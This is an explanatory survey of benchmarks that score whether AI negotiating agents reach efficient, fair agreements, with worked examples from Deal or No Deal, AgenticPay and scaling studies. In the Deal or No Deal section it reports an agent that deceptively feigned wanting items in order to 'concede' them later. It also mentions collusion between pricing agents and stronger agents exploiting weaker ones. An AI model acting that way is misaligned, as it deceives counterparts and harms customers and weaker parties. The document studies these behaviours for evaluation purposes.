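# Benchmarks for Whether AI Agents Reach Efficient Agreements

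## What an efficient agreement is and how it is scored

A benchmark for efficient agreement has AI agents negotiate with each other, then uses a program to compare their deal with the best deals available to them. Most of the agents are large language models that a developer has equipped with prompts, memory and planning steps (a harness) so that they can act over many turns. The agents bargain over a price, the terms of a contract, how to divide a set of goods, or the use of a shared resource. The test's designer decides beforehand how much every possible outcome is worth to each side. An agreement is efficient if no other possible deal would have been better for one party without being worse for another.

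The agreement rate does not measure efficiency. Two agents can reach a deal in every negotiation and still leave much of the available value unclaimed. Comparing the agents' results with each other doesn't measure efficiency either, because an agent can do better than its counterpart and still get less than a better deal would have given it.

### Why negotiation needs its own tests

A negotiation is a mixed-motive game, meaning that the parties gain by cooperating but disagree about who gets what. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) places such games in the broad middle of a range between pure common interest, where anything that raises one player's payoff also raises the others', and pure conflict, where one player's gain is always another's loss. When two players have two moves each and rank the four possible outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct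 games, and in the vast majority the players have some interest in common. With a third player, pure conflict almost disappears, because two of the three can usually gain by working together, even if only against the third.

AI researchers have put much of their effort into games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keyword, which they acknowledge is a rough method, and counted citations. About 10–15% of the multi-agent work cited by machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers dealt with conflict, compared with 2% of that cited by economics papers and 4% of that cited by other multi-agent papers. They suggest that one reason is convenience, because a standard calculation finds the best strategy in a two-player zero-sum game, and that strategy comes with a worst-case guarantee.

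Neither a win rate nor a single shared score is enough to evaluate a negotiation. A win rate works for chess, but in a negotiation it would count an agent that takes 60 points against 40 as the winner, even if both sides could have had 70. A shared score works for a team game, but a negotiating agent that gives everything away may bring the pair a respectable total while leaving the person it bargains for with nothing. A mixed-motive test therefore has to record what each side got, what both could have had, and who the other side was. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) makes the general point that social intelligence is relative and can be measured only after specifying the other agents and the range of environments.

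For problems of this kind, Dafoe and colleagues proposed a research field called Cooperative AI, which studies how people and machines can find ways to improve their joint welfare. Dafoe and colleagues group the necessary capabilities into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions. The field takes the agents' basic preferences as given, whereas alignment research tries to make a machine's goals match its owner's. Even a perfectly aligned agent has to deal with agents that serve someone else.

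Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, who co-wrote the paper, are trustees of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that began with a commitment of $15 million and funds work in the field, including benchmarks and metrics. The Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024*, which announces a competition for language-model agents, defines an agent's cooperative intelligence as its "ability to achieve its goals in ways that also ...", across many kinds of setting and counterpart. An agent doesn't meet this definition if it sacrifices its own goals or achieves them by making everyone else worse off. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) narrows the definition to achieving mutual gains, and tests agents in settings where an agent does well if and only if it takes the opportunities for such gains. The Foundation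 concedes that researchers have yet to define the underlying skills fully. The definition also leaves "social welfare" open, and a benchmark has to put a number on it.

### A negotiation over two issues

Suppose A and B negotiate over two issues. Issue one is worth 70 points to A and 30 to B; issue two is worth 30 to A and 70 to B. They can split each issue in any proportion, and a party that gets half of an issue gets half the points that issue is worth to them. If they fail to agree, each receives 20 points. This is the walk-away value, also called the reservation value or BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement).

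Write a and b for the points that a deal gives to A and B, and a₀ and b₀ for their walk-away values. The definitions are then:

- a deal is acceptable if a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀ (economists call such a deal individually rational)
- joint surplus = (a − a₀) + (b − b₀)
- share of joint surplus reached = the joint surplus of the deal ÷ the largest joint surplus possible
- Nash product = (a − a₀) × (b − b₀)
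- a deal is Pareto-efficient if no other possible deal gives one party more and the other at least as much

Both sides gain more by trading across issues than by the obvious compromise of splitting each issue evenly. An even split gives each side 35 + 15 = 50 points, 30 more than walking away, for a joint surplus of 60 and a Nash product of 900. If A instead takes all of issue one and B takes all of issue two, each gets 70 points, 50 more than walking away. The joint surplus rises to 100 and the Nash product to 2,500. In this kind of trade, called logrolling, each side gives way on what matters less to it in return for what matters more.

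Now suppose A takes all of issue one and half of issue two. A has 85 points and B has 35, so the gains are 65 and 15, the joint surplus is 80 and the Nash product is 975. The deal is lopsided but Pareto-efficient, because any change that gave B more points would leave A with fewer.

| Deal | Points A / B | Joint surplus | Smaller gain | Nash product | Pareto-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both issues split in half | 50 / 50 | 60 | 30 | 900 | no |
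| A takes 90% of issue one, B takes 90% of issue two | 66 / 66 | 92 | 46 | 2,116 | no |
| A takes issue one and half of issue two | 85 / 35 | 80 | 15 | 975 | yes |
| Full trade | 70 / 70 | 100 | 50 | 2,500 | yes |
| A takes everything | 100 / 0 | 60 | −20 | not defined | yes, but not acceptable |

The set of all Pareto-efficient deals is the Pareto frontier. Here it consists of two straight lines that meet at the full trade. Starting from 100/0, A's most efficient concession is issue two, where B gains 7 points for every 3 that A loses. Once B holds all of issue two, A can concede only issue one, where B gains 3 points for every 7 that A loses. Moving from the middle of the diagram towards the full trade creates value. Moving along the frontier from 70/70 to 85/35 only claims value for A, who gains 15 points while B loses 35.

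A yes-or-no verdict on efficiency is a weak score. In the table, the near-miss at 66/66 fails because both sides do better at 70/70, while 85/35 passes with a smaller joint surplus than 66/66. An efficient agreement may also be unacceptable to one side. Giving A everything is efficient, but B would reject it.

### When the largest total and efficiency coincide

When the parties can pay each other, a deal is efficient exactly when it has the largest joint surplus. Suppose one point is worth one pound to both parties and each values every further pound equally. From the full trade at 70/70, B can pay A 15 pounds, which leaves A with 85 and B with 55. B is then 20 better off than in the lopsided deal and A is no worse off, so the lopsided deal is no longer efficient. The same is true of any deal whose total is below 140, because the parties can switch to the full trade and use a payment to share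 the gain. If a deal already has the highest total, one side can gain only if the other loses.

The distinction goes back to Nash (1950), *The Bargaining Problem*, the paper from which the Nash product takes its name. Nash gives an example of barter between two people, Bill and Jack, who own nine small goods between them. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. By the values in Nash's table, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a total of 17 and a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise to 18 but the product would fall to 56, so the barter solution does not have the highest total. If Bill and Jack can also use money, they should pick the exchange with the highest total and settle the difference in cash so that each gains 9.

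A benchmark can therefore use joint surplus as a complete measure of efficiency when agents bargain only over price and both sides' payoffs are in money. Joint surplus is one of several measures when they negotiate over several issues without side payments.

### Total, worst-off and product

A designer who wants a single number usually uses the parties' total gain, the smallest gain to any party, or the Nash product.

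The total does not measure how the gains are divided. An 85/35 deal scores 80 and the even split scores 60, although B gets 15 points less from the 85/35 deal. The deal with the highest total can also be one that a side would refuse. If B's walk-away value were 75 instead of 20, the full trade at 70/70 would still have the highest total, but B would do better by leaving. For this reason, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that economists do not usually count the highest total as a solution to a bargaining problem.

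Looking only at the worst-off party's gain has the opposite defect, because it ignores any gain above the minimum. If A takes 65% of each issue, the result is 65/35. B gains 15, the same as at 85/35, so both deals get the same score even though A gets 20 points less at 65/35. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) avoids this by applying the worst-off rule only to deals that are already Pareto-efficient.

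The Nash product lies between the two. It is high when the gains are both large and evenly split, and zero when either party gets only its walk-away value. The zero can be misleading, because the deal that gives A about 91.4 points and B exactly 20 is on the frontier and has a joint surplus of 71.4, yet its Nash product is the same as that of no deal. The size of the product is also hard to interpret. The even split has a product of 900 and the lopsided deal 975, but that 8% difference doesn't show B's loss or A's larger gain. Two losses also multiply to a positive number, so a designer has to restrict the product to acceptable deals.

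Nash derived the product rule from three conditions for a reasonable solution: neither party can do better without making the other worse off; a symmetric situation has a symmetric outcome; and removing deals the parties would not have chosen does not change their choice. It is the only rule that meets these conditions whatever units each side's utility is measured in. The example shows how the proof works. Dividing each party's gains by 50 turns the full trade into (1, 1). No other deal then has rescaled gains that add up to more than 2; the lopsided one comes to 1.3 + 0.3 = 1.6. We can therefore draw a large symmetric square around all the deals, with one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If every point in the square were available, (1, 1) would be the only outcome that is both symmetric and efficient. Removing the points that were never available does not change the choice,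 so (1, 1) is also the solution to the original problem.

All three measures choose the full trade in the example because the example is symmetric. If B's walk-away value rises to 50, they choose different deals. The total is still highest at 70/70, where A gains 50 and B only 20. The Nash product is highest at about 68.3/70.7, which is slightly better for B. The worst-off rule chooses 49/79, where both gain 29. A fourth rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained, and chooses about 56.5/75.8. All of these deals are efficient. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* uses the term "normative disagreement" for this situation, in which agents whose developers trained them separately, on different ideas of welfare, may each hold out for a different efficient deal and may end up with no deal.

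All these measures count only the parties to the agreement, so a high score in a two-party test is good news only if the deal harms nobody else. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that the public generally wants firms to compete on price, so two pricing agents that maximise their joint surplus are colluding at customers' expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists collusion as a separate failure from miscoordination and conflict.

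### Who assigns the points

Drawing a Pareto frontier requires knowing what every possible deal is worth to every party. Benchmark designers can't get these values from a transcript, because a negotiator has reason to overstate its needs and a language model has no stake in a delivery date until someone gives it one. They therefore put the values in each agent's instructions, for example 70 points for the first issue and 30 for the second. An agent that disregards these values will score badly even if it negotiates skillfully, so a low score may also mean that the agent didn't follow its instructions.

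In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility, which Nash uses, points describe choices between gambles. A's 70 points for issue one mean that A would be indifferent between getting that issue for certain and taking a 70% chance of getting both issues, with nothing otherwise. Such choices determine A's scale except for its zero point and unit. Nothing in either party's choices shows that a point for A matters as much as a point for B.

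If the designer had tripled B's numbers, to values of 90 and 210 and a walk-away value of 60, B would make exactly the same choices. But the acceptable deal with the highest total would now leave A at its walk-away value of 20 and give B about 91.4 in B's original points. The worst-off rule would instead favor A, with 82.5 for A and about 40.8 for B in those same original points, because B's gains would look three times as large. Only the Nash product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would still select 70/70.

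So a designer who reports joint surplus has to decide how much each party's gains count. Giving each party a maximum of 100 points is a common-sense choice, which treats the whole bundle as equally important to both. Counting in money treats a pound as equally important to whoever receives it. Smith and colleagues avoid comparing the parties' gains by classifying strategies in advance as cooperative or not, then scoring an agent by the proportion of participants who end up playing jointly cooperative strategies. However, someone has to decide what counts as cooperative in each scenario, and the score doesn't directly measure how much value the parties left unused.

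### What a benchmark has to specify

Points are only one of the things a designer must settle before a result means anything. Every benchmark of this kind fixes six parts:

- Payoffs: the value of each outcome to each party, the walk-away values, and whether the parties can split issues or pay each other. If A and B could not split issues, only four deals would exist: 100/0, 70/70, 30/30 and 0/100.
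- Information: what each party knows of the other's values. Nash assumes full knowledge on both sides; when walk-away values are private, even ideal negotiators may have to forgo some gains.
- Protocol: who may make offers, for how many rounds, with how much free conversation, and whether a deal binds.
- Partner: a copy of the same model (self-play), a different model (cross-play), a scripted opponent or a person.
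- Score: which of the measures above the designer uses, and how a breakdown counts. Six full trades and four breakdowns average 60% of the possible joint surplus, and so do ten even splits.
- Baseline: what the result stands against. Splitting everything in half reaches 60% of the joint surplus without any negotiation, and dividing both issues at random also averages 60%. A pair of agents that reaches 65% has barely improved on a coin.

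Results from two benchmarks that differ in any of these are hard to compare, even if both report a "share of joint surplus".

### Bad play and bad cooperation

When two agents stop at 50/50, you can't tell from the score alone what went wrong. One of them may play badly and accept offers it should refuse, or both may play sensibly for themselves and never find the trade. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) offers a way to distinguish these two failures. It studies delegation games, in which several people, the principals, each hand their affairs to one agent, and the agents then deal with one another. The paper defines four quantities. Two measure how closely preferences match, one between each agent and its principal and the other between the agents. The remaining two measure capability.

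Individual capability holds fixed what everyone else does and asks how good the agent's reply was:

individual capability = (payoff obtained − payoff of the worst reply) ÷ (payoff of the best reply − payoff of the worst reply)

Collective capability compares the group's average payoff, w, with what self-interested play would bring. Let w* be the highest average possible. Let w₀ be the lowest average in any Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own move. For agents that each play without error:

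collective capability = (w − w₀) ÷ (w* − w₀)

Agents that make mistakes may settle into outcomes worse than any equilibrium. For such agents, Sourbut and colleagues replace w₀ in the numerator with a lower floor, wε, which is the worst average that agents of their individual capability could settle into.

In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to each car, and a beachfront road, worth 2. Congestion reduces the value to each car by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beachfront road. The motorway is the better choice whether the other car takes the motorway (3 against 2) or the beachfront road (6 against 0). Two drivers who each choose best for themselves therefore both take the motorway and average 3, although they would average 4 if they took different roads. They score 1 for individual capability and 0 for collective capability.

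The measure also fits A and B. Suppose each names the shares it demands at the same time, and they reach a deal only if the demands are compatible. If both demand everything, there is no deal, and neither can do better by changing only its own demand, because the only compatible demand would be for nothing. This breakdown is the worst equilibrium, with an average of 20, and the best possible average is 70. The even split scores (50 − 20) ÷ (70 − 20) = 0.6, which equals its share of joint surplus reached. Under this protocol, and for agents that make no individual errors, the share of joint surplus that benchmarks usually report therefore measures collective capability. The two scores differ under a protocol whose worst equilibrium is better than a breakdown.

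From the definitions it follows that the agents' shortfall from the best average has two parts:

w* − w = (w₀ − wε) + (1 − collective capability) × (w* − w₀)

The first bracket is the loss from poor individual play, and the rest is the loss from poor cooperation. Sourbut and colleagues prove a corresponding upper limit on the principals' loss, with further terms for misaligned agents and differences of scale. Even agents that are perfectly aligned with their principals and perfectly capable, alone and together, guarantee the principals only a Pareto-efficient outcome. The principals are certain to get the highest total payoff only if the relative scale of the agents' payoffs matches that of the principals' own.

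Agents that fail to cooperate can lose most of the payoff they could have had, even if neither makes a mistake. In a game that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe, two agents each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their half of a service, and the service is only as good as the worse half. Each agent receives that quality as its payoff, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower number, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that chooses 6 while the other chooses 7 gets 10, so each has reason to undercut the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2 each.

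The delegation paper provides little evidence about actual AI systems, and does not claim otherwise. Its experiments use randomly generated games and no language models. In games of about ten outcomes, the principals' welfare rose with each of the four quantities. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to the ease of coordinating in such small games. They also tried to estimate the four quantities from samples of play in 100 random games with between ten and 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because measuring capability requires comparing agents' results with better or worse outcomes, which agents of fixed ability may never produce.

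Estimating capability therefore requires observing the same agents both alone and together. In the car example, a car that leaves the motorway to the other gets 2, when its best reply would have earned 3. An observer who saw only that outcome would mistake cooperation for poor driving ability.

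## Dividing items that each side values differently

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained neural networks to negotiate in English over how to divide a set of books, hats and balls. The game resembles the negotiation between A and B, except that the players divide whole items and neither sees the other's values. The 2017 agents are primitive by current standards, but people still use the game. Softmax's *Negotiation Games*, an online league, runs on a version of it. Each entrant submits a prompt that tells Claude how to bargain.

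### Books, hats and balls

Each pool holds five to seven items of three types. Each player receives private values under which the whole pool is worth 10 points. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so the players can't both score 10. After ten turns, they may stop without a deal. Both score zero if they do, or if they report different deals at the end. Since walking away is worth zero, every deal is acceptable and the joint surplus is the sum of the two scores.

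One pool from the paper contains four books, two hats and a ball. The agent's values are 5 for each hat and nothing for the rest. The person's values are 1 for each book, 2 for each hat and 2 for the ball. There are 30 ways to divide these items, and only three are Pareto-efficient. All three give the person the books and the ball, which the agent has no use for, and they differ only in who gets the hats:

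| Division | Agent / person | Total | Pareto-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes both hats | 10 / 6 | 16 | yes |
| One hat each, person takes the rest | 5 / 8 | 13 | yes |
| Person takes everything | 0 / 10 | 10 | yes |
| Two books and a hat each, ball to the person | 5 / 6 | 11 | no |
| Agent takes everything except the ball | 10 / 2 | 12 | no |

In the recorded conversation, the agent began by asking for everything except the ball. The person refused, the agent then asked only for the hats, and they agreed on 10/6. Lewis and colleagues classify this as deception, because the agent pretended to want the books so that it could later "concede" them without losing any points. Nobody had programmed the agent to do this. The final deal has the highest possible total, whereas the opening demand would have wasted the four points the books were worth to the person.

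How much the players can gain by trading depends on how differently they value the items. If their values were identical, their scores would add up to 10 under every division, so every division would be efficient, however badly they negotiated. *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and o1. It selected 50 difficult cases from a set of 526, treating cases as more difficult when the two sides' values were closer. Such cases test whether agents can divide items fairly, but they leave little room to test efficiency.

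### Training an agent to bargain

Lewis and colleagues first collected 5,808 conversations between people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Workers received 15 cents per conversation and a bonus of 5 cents for a maximum score. The conversations covered 2,236 combinations of items and values. The researchers kept 252 of these combinations for testing.

The first agent was a recurrent neural network trained to imitate people. Given the agent's values for the items and the conversation so far, it learned to predict the next word a person would write and, at the end, the division the two people would report. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily.

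The researchers then tried two ways of making the agent pursue points. One was reinforcement learning, in which the agent held 4,086 simulated conversations with a frozen copy of the imitation agent. After each conversation, training made the words the agent had chosen more likely if its own points were above its running average and less likely if they were below. The researchers kept the partner frozen because when both sides learned, their language drifted away from English.

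In the other method, the agent planned ahead before each message. It drafted ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best average score. Another agent combined this planning with reinforcement learning.

The table gives the results. The last column is the share of all negotiations that ended in an efficient deal, which is the agreement rate multiplied by the share of deals that were efficient.

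| Agent | Opponent | Average points, agent / opponent | Agreement rate | Efficient, of deals | Efficient, of all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | imitation | 5.4 / 5.5 | 87.9% | 49.6% | 44% |
| Reinforcement | imitation | 7.1 / 4.2 | 89.9% | 58.6% | 53% |
| Look-ahead | imitation | 7.3 / 5.1 | 92.9% | 63.7% | 59% |
| Combined | imitation | 8.3 / 4.2 | 94.4% | 74.8% | 71% |
| Imitation | people | 4.7 / 5.8 | 76.5% | 66.2% | 51% |
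| Reinforcement | people | 4.3 / 5.0 | 67.3% | 69.1% | 47% |
| Look-ahead | people | 5.2 / 5.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% | 56% |
| Combined | people | 4.6 / 4.2 | 57.2% | 82.4% | 47% |
| People | people | 6.0 each | 80.1% | 76.9% | 62% |

Lewis and colleagues conclude that their best agents reach agreement more often than people do, score higher, and are about as efficient, but this is true only against the imitation agent. When the combined agent negotiated with people, who believed they were talking to another person, more than four in ten negotiations failed. Its deals were more often efficient than those between two people, but it produced fewer efficient deals overall than either the look-ahead agent or the imitation agent.

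People would rather score zero than give in to an opponent that kept rewording the same demand. The agent could not learn this in training because it practiced against a copy of itself that compromised too readily.

A rising Pareto rate can also reflect harder bargaining. In the pool with the hats, an agent that insists on both hats and leaves everything else reaches an efficient deal whenever its opponent accepts. Among negotiations with the imitation agent that ended in a deal, the combined agent averaged 8.8 points, up from 6.2 for the imitation agent in the same seat. The opponent's average fell from 6.2 to 4.5, so 1.7 of the 2.6 points gained came from the opponent and 0.9 was new value.

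### Choosing an agent as a game of its own

The combined agent's agreement rate was 94% with one kind of partner and 57% with another, so neither figure describes the agent by itself. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by treating the choice of agent as a game in which each user picks an agent before bargaining starts. A prompted language model produces offers and replies for whatever scenario it receives, so picking a model means picking a complete way of negotiating. *AI Mediators* (2025) describes the same structure as an "agent design game", in which a player's payoff is what its agent earns and can also include the cost of training and running that agent.

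A game of this kind is a meta-game, and it is empirical when the payoffs come from recorded play. The usual steps are:

1. List the agents that a user could choose. Smithline and colleagues used nine language-model variants, together with agents trained by reinforcement learning and simple rule-based (heuristic) strategies.
2. Have the agents bargain in every pairing, including each agent with a copy of itself, over many item pools.
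3. Average the points in each pairing and enter them in a payoff table.
4. Find a Nash equilibrium of the table: a choice of agent for each user, or a set of probabilities with which each user chooses, such that no user can expect more points by switching alone.
5. Compute each agent's regret, which is the number of points a user would lose by choosing that agent while the other user keeps to the equilibrium.
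6. Draw a new sample at random from the recorded games, allowing repeats, then rebuild the table and solve it again. Repeating this many times (bootstrapping) shows how much the equilibrium depends on luck.

The results of Lewis and colleagues supply most of a small meta-game. Suppose two users can each choose either the imitation agent or the combined agent, and round the imitation agent's score against its copy to 5.5:

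| First user's choice | Second user picks imitation | Second user picks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.5 / 5.5 | 4.2 / 8.3 |
| Combined | 8.3 / 4.2 | x / x |

The paper does not report the score, x, that each of two combined agents gets against the other, and the equilibrium depends on it. If x is above 4.2, the combined agent is the better choice whatever the other user does, so both users choose it. If x is 5, the two combined agents total 10 points, while two imitation agents would total 11.

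Suppose instead that two stubborn agents usually fail to agree, and x is only 2. The best choice against an imitation agent is then the combined agent, and the best choice against a combined agent is the imitation agent. In one equilibrium each user picks the combined agent with probability 0.56. Both agents then earn the same on average:

- imitation: 0.44 × 5.5 + 0.56 × 4.2 ≈ 4.8
- combined: 0.44 × 8.3 + 0.56 × 2 ≈ 4.8

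The pair's expected total is about 9.5. In self-play the imitation agent would total 11 and the combined agent 4, so neither self-play score predicts what users would get. There are also two equilibria in which one user picks the combined agent and the other picks the imitation agent, for a total of 12.5. An analyst who reports welfare "at equilibrium" therefore has to specify which equilibrium.

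The cost of running an agent can also change the result. If the combined agent cost the equivalent of 3 points more to run, it would earn a net 5.3 points against an imitation agent. Two users whose imitation agents earn 5.5 each would then have no reason to switch to it.

Smithline and colleagues judged the agents by regret, welfare, and whether the division was envy-free, meaning that neither side would prefer the other's share. The 10/6 deal over the hats is envy-free because the person's share is worth 6 points to the person, and the agent's hats would be worth 4. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of welfare and fairness. They were also the least exploitable, which in game theory usually means that an opponent can gain least by adapting its play to theirs.

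A rigid rule-based strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models. Self-play could easily miss such a weakness, because a model that yields to pressure may never pressure its own copy. Scripted opponents can test for it at little cost, and Softmax supplies two for its league: a "haggler" that makes concessions and a stubborn "hardliner".

Smithline and colleagues also gave the models increasing amounts of strategic advice in the prompt, and blatant mistakes became less common. Their ranking therefore depends on the prompts as well as the models. It also depends on which agents are included, since adding one strong agent can change which of the others are worth choosing. In the small example, the imitation agent is the only sensible choice until the combined agent is added. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o3-mini from early 2025, so anyone choosing an agent now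 would have to repeat the comparison with current models.

### Measuring capability and exploitation

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied how negotiation outcomes change as agents become more capable. They ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models and up to ten agents per game, and varied how strongly the agents' interests conflicted. The three types of game were item allocation, treaty bargaining, and participatory budgeting, in which a group jointly decides which shared projects to pay for.

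Their main measure of capability is a model's Elo rating on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Under the standard Elo formula, a model rated d points above another should win a share 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes, so a lead of 100 points corresponds to 64%. The rating measures which answers people prefer rather than bargaining skill, and a model with a high rating may do well in these games simply because it follows its instructions and keeps track of what each item is worth to it. The other measure is the reasoning-token budget, the amount of text a model may write for its own use before it replies.

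*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (April 2026), a Princeton senior thesis and an earlier version of the work, defines an exploitation index that compares what an agent received with what it would have received under a fair division. For items and treaties, the fair division is the Nash bargaining solution, the deal with the highest Nash product.

Another of the 2017 pools holds three books, three hats and a ball. The person values a book at 2 and a hat at 1, the agent values them the other way round, and the ball is worth 1 to both. The agent took the hats and the ball and the person took the books, so the agent scored 7 and the person 6. The product of their scores, 42, is the highest possible, and giving the ball to the person instead would produce the same product. If the agent had also kept one of the books, it would have scored 8 and the person 4. That division is Pareto-efficient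 too, but compared with the fair 7/6 division, the agent gains one point and the person loses two.

A lopsided score isn't always exploitation by this standard. In the pool with the two valuable hats, 10/6 is the fair division because its product is 60, compared with 40 for 5/8. The agent's opening demand, 10/2, would have left the person four points short without giving the agent more than its fair amount. A benchmark needs a separate efficiency score to detect this, because the demand wastes points rather than extracting them from the person.

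For participatory budgeting, the thesis uses Lindahl cost sharing, in which those who benefit more from a shared project pay more towards it. Suppose a project costs 12 and is worth 15 to one party and 9 to the other. In the simplest version, they pay in proportion to these benefits, so the first pays 7.5 and the second 4.5. If the second party's agent persuades the first to pay 10, the second pays 2 and has extracted 2.5, the difference from its proportional share.

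### What happens as agents get stronger

Zhang and colleagues report that greater capability raised both joint efficiency and the amount that stronger agents extracted from weaker ones. Play turned from fair to exploitative at a capability level that the frontier models of the time had already reached. Their abstract gives no effect sizes, so it supports the direction of both trends but doesn't show how much a given lead in Elo changes either outcome.

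*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied bargaining in supply chains. Agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the best possible surplus. The main result was that this efficiency depended on the model's capability. Contracts with suboptimal terms accounted for 63.4% of the missing surplus. Agents took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and they lost 33.8% of the best possible surplus once the study discounted later deals. A game without this discounting would not show that loss.

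*LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators and found, by contrast, that better models did not negotiate better. The models tended to fix on the extreme ends of the range of possible agreements, whatever their bargaining position. Four models are a small sample for inferring a trend, and where a deal falls within that range mainly affects how the two sides split the value. The result therefore casts more doubt on the idea that capability always improves bargaining than on the finding about joint efficiency.

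In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang and colleagues also found limits to the trend. When competition was high, more capable models no longer did consistently better. Larger reasoning budgets did not reliably bring bargaining gains either. One possible reason is that small negotiations seldom require difficult calculation. A model that knew both sides' values could quickly check all 30 divisions of the books, hats and ball. When the other side's values are hidden, the model has to learn them from the conversation, and more private reasoning doesn't supply them.

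The results for treaties are harder to interpret. The paper finds that treaty bargaining stayed more stable than the other two games when agents differed in capability. This would make sense if a treaty's terms bind everyone, since a strong agent can't keep a term for itself as it can keep a hat. However, the thesis reports that signs of exploitation were strongest in item allocation and in the treaty game (which it calls diplomatic accords). The thesis also found that scarcity made coordination the main difficulty in participatory budgeting. For example, two agents who together have just enough money for one project can each pledge their money to a different project and complete neither.

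"Stable" and "exploitative" may have different meanings in the two versions, or the later experiments may have changed the result. Either way, it is too early to conclude that treaties protect weaker parties. The numbers can't be compared from the abstracts, because the thesis's abstract gives no counts or effect sizes to set against the paper's 5,000 games and 30 models. In both versions, more capable agents generally get better results.

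The thesis also explains how a capability advantage can persist, and sometimes grow, in groups of more than two agents, though it describes these experiments as preliminary. This happens through coalitions and focal points, which are options that stand out so clearly that everyone expects everyone else to settle on them. An agent whose proposal becomes the focal point can gain without outbargaining each of the others.

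### Does a stronger agent leave both sides better off?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, in which at least one side gains and neither loses. In the 2017 results, for example, when the combined agent replaced the imitation agent against an imitation opponent, that side's average rose from 5.4 to 8.3, but the opponent's fell from 5.5 to 4.2. The total still rose from 10.9 to 12.5, so the stronger agent created value overall.

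After the change, the opponent received about 34% of the total. At that share, the total would have had to reach about 16.4 for the opponent to keep its original 5.5 points. A rise in joint efficiency therefore compensates the weaker side only if it outweighs the fall in that side's share.

Negotiations with people give a worse result. When people faced the combined agent instead of the imitation agent, their average score fell from 5.8 to 4.2, and the agent's fell from 4.7 to 4.6. The user who chose the stronger bargainer therefore gained nothing, and the other person lost more than a quarter of their points. These agents are far simpler than current language models, so the size of the loss doesn't carry over. Recent models can also produce unequal results. In a staff market that Anthropic ran in December 2025, buyers with a weaker agent paid more on average when the seller had a stronger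 one, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*.

All these comparisons change the agent on only one side. If both users switch from the imitation agent to the combined one, the result depends on x, the missing entry in the payoff table. Both gain if two combined agents average more than 5.5 points each, and lose if they average less.

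## Contracts with several terms: AgenticPay and an audit of where value is lost

A commercial contract usually sets a price and other terms, such as a delivery date or a warranty. The parties can use the price to share whatever the other terms are worth, unlike the players who divide books, hats and balls, who can't pay each other. *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) tests whether AI agents find the terms that are worth most to both sides together.

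The revised version of AgenticPay has 160 tasks in four business settings: online shopping, taxi rides, food delivery and apartment rental. The products come from real data, including Amazon reviews, New York taxi records and Airbnb listings, and prices run from $2 for a restaurant item to $12,400 a month for an apartment. Each setting appears in eight market structures, with five tasks for each combination. The structures range from one buyer, one seller and one product to several of each.

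Each agent receives a limit price and a set of private weights for how much the other terms matter to it. Before each message, it writes private notes estimating its counterpart's limit price and strategy. The message must contain a complete contract, and the parties have a deal when both propose compatible contracts. If there are several sellers, the buyer also chooses which one to address on each turn.

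### Why price can't create value

In simplified form, with every term valued in money, the two sides' gains are:

- buyer's gain = buyer's top price − price + value of the other terms to the buyer
- seller's gain = price − seller's lowest price + value of the other terms to the seller

A term that costs the seller money has a negative value to the seller. When we add the two gains, the price cancels out:

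- joint surplus = buyer's top price − seller's lowest price + value of the other terms to both

Suppose a tenant would pay up to $1,500 a month for an apartment and the landlord would accept as little as $1,320. A parking space is worth $140 a month to the tenant and costs the landlord $20. Without the parking space, the joint surplus is $180 at any rent, because each extra dollar of rent only moves a dollar from the tenant to the landlord. Adding the parking space raises the joint surplus to $300, and the rent determines how they share the extra $120.

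The first version of AgenticPay had 111 tasks in which the agents bargained only over price. Every price between the buyer's and seller's limits was therefore efficient, and the benchmark's main score could measure only how even the split was and how quickly the agents agreed. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 86.9 out of 100, which is about what a 72/28 split would score at the speed it closed deals. Liu and colleagues added the other terms in the revised version, so a deal can now waste value as well as divide it unevenly.

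### Two different deals with the same score

The main score is called GlobalScore. It first expresses each side's gain as a fraction of the largest possible joint surplus, and then computes:

- quality = 4 × buyer's fraction × seller's fraction
- GlobalScore in the first round = 10 for reaching a deal + 80 × quality + 10 for efficiency

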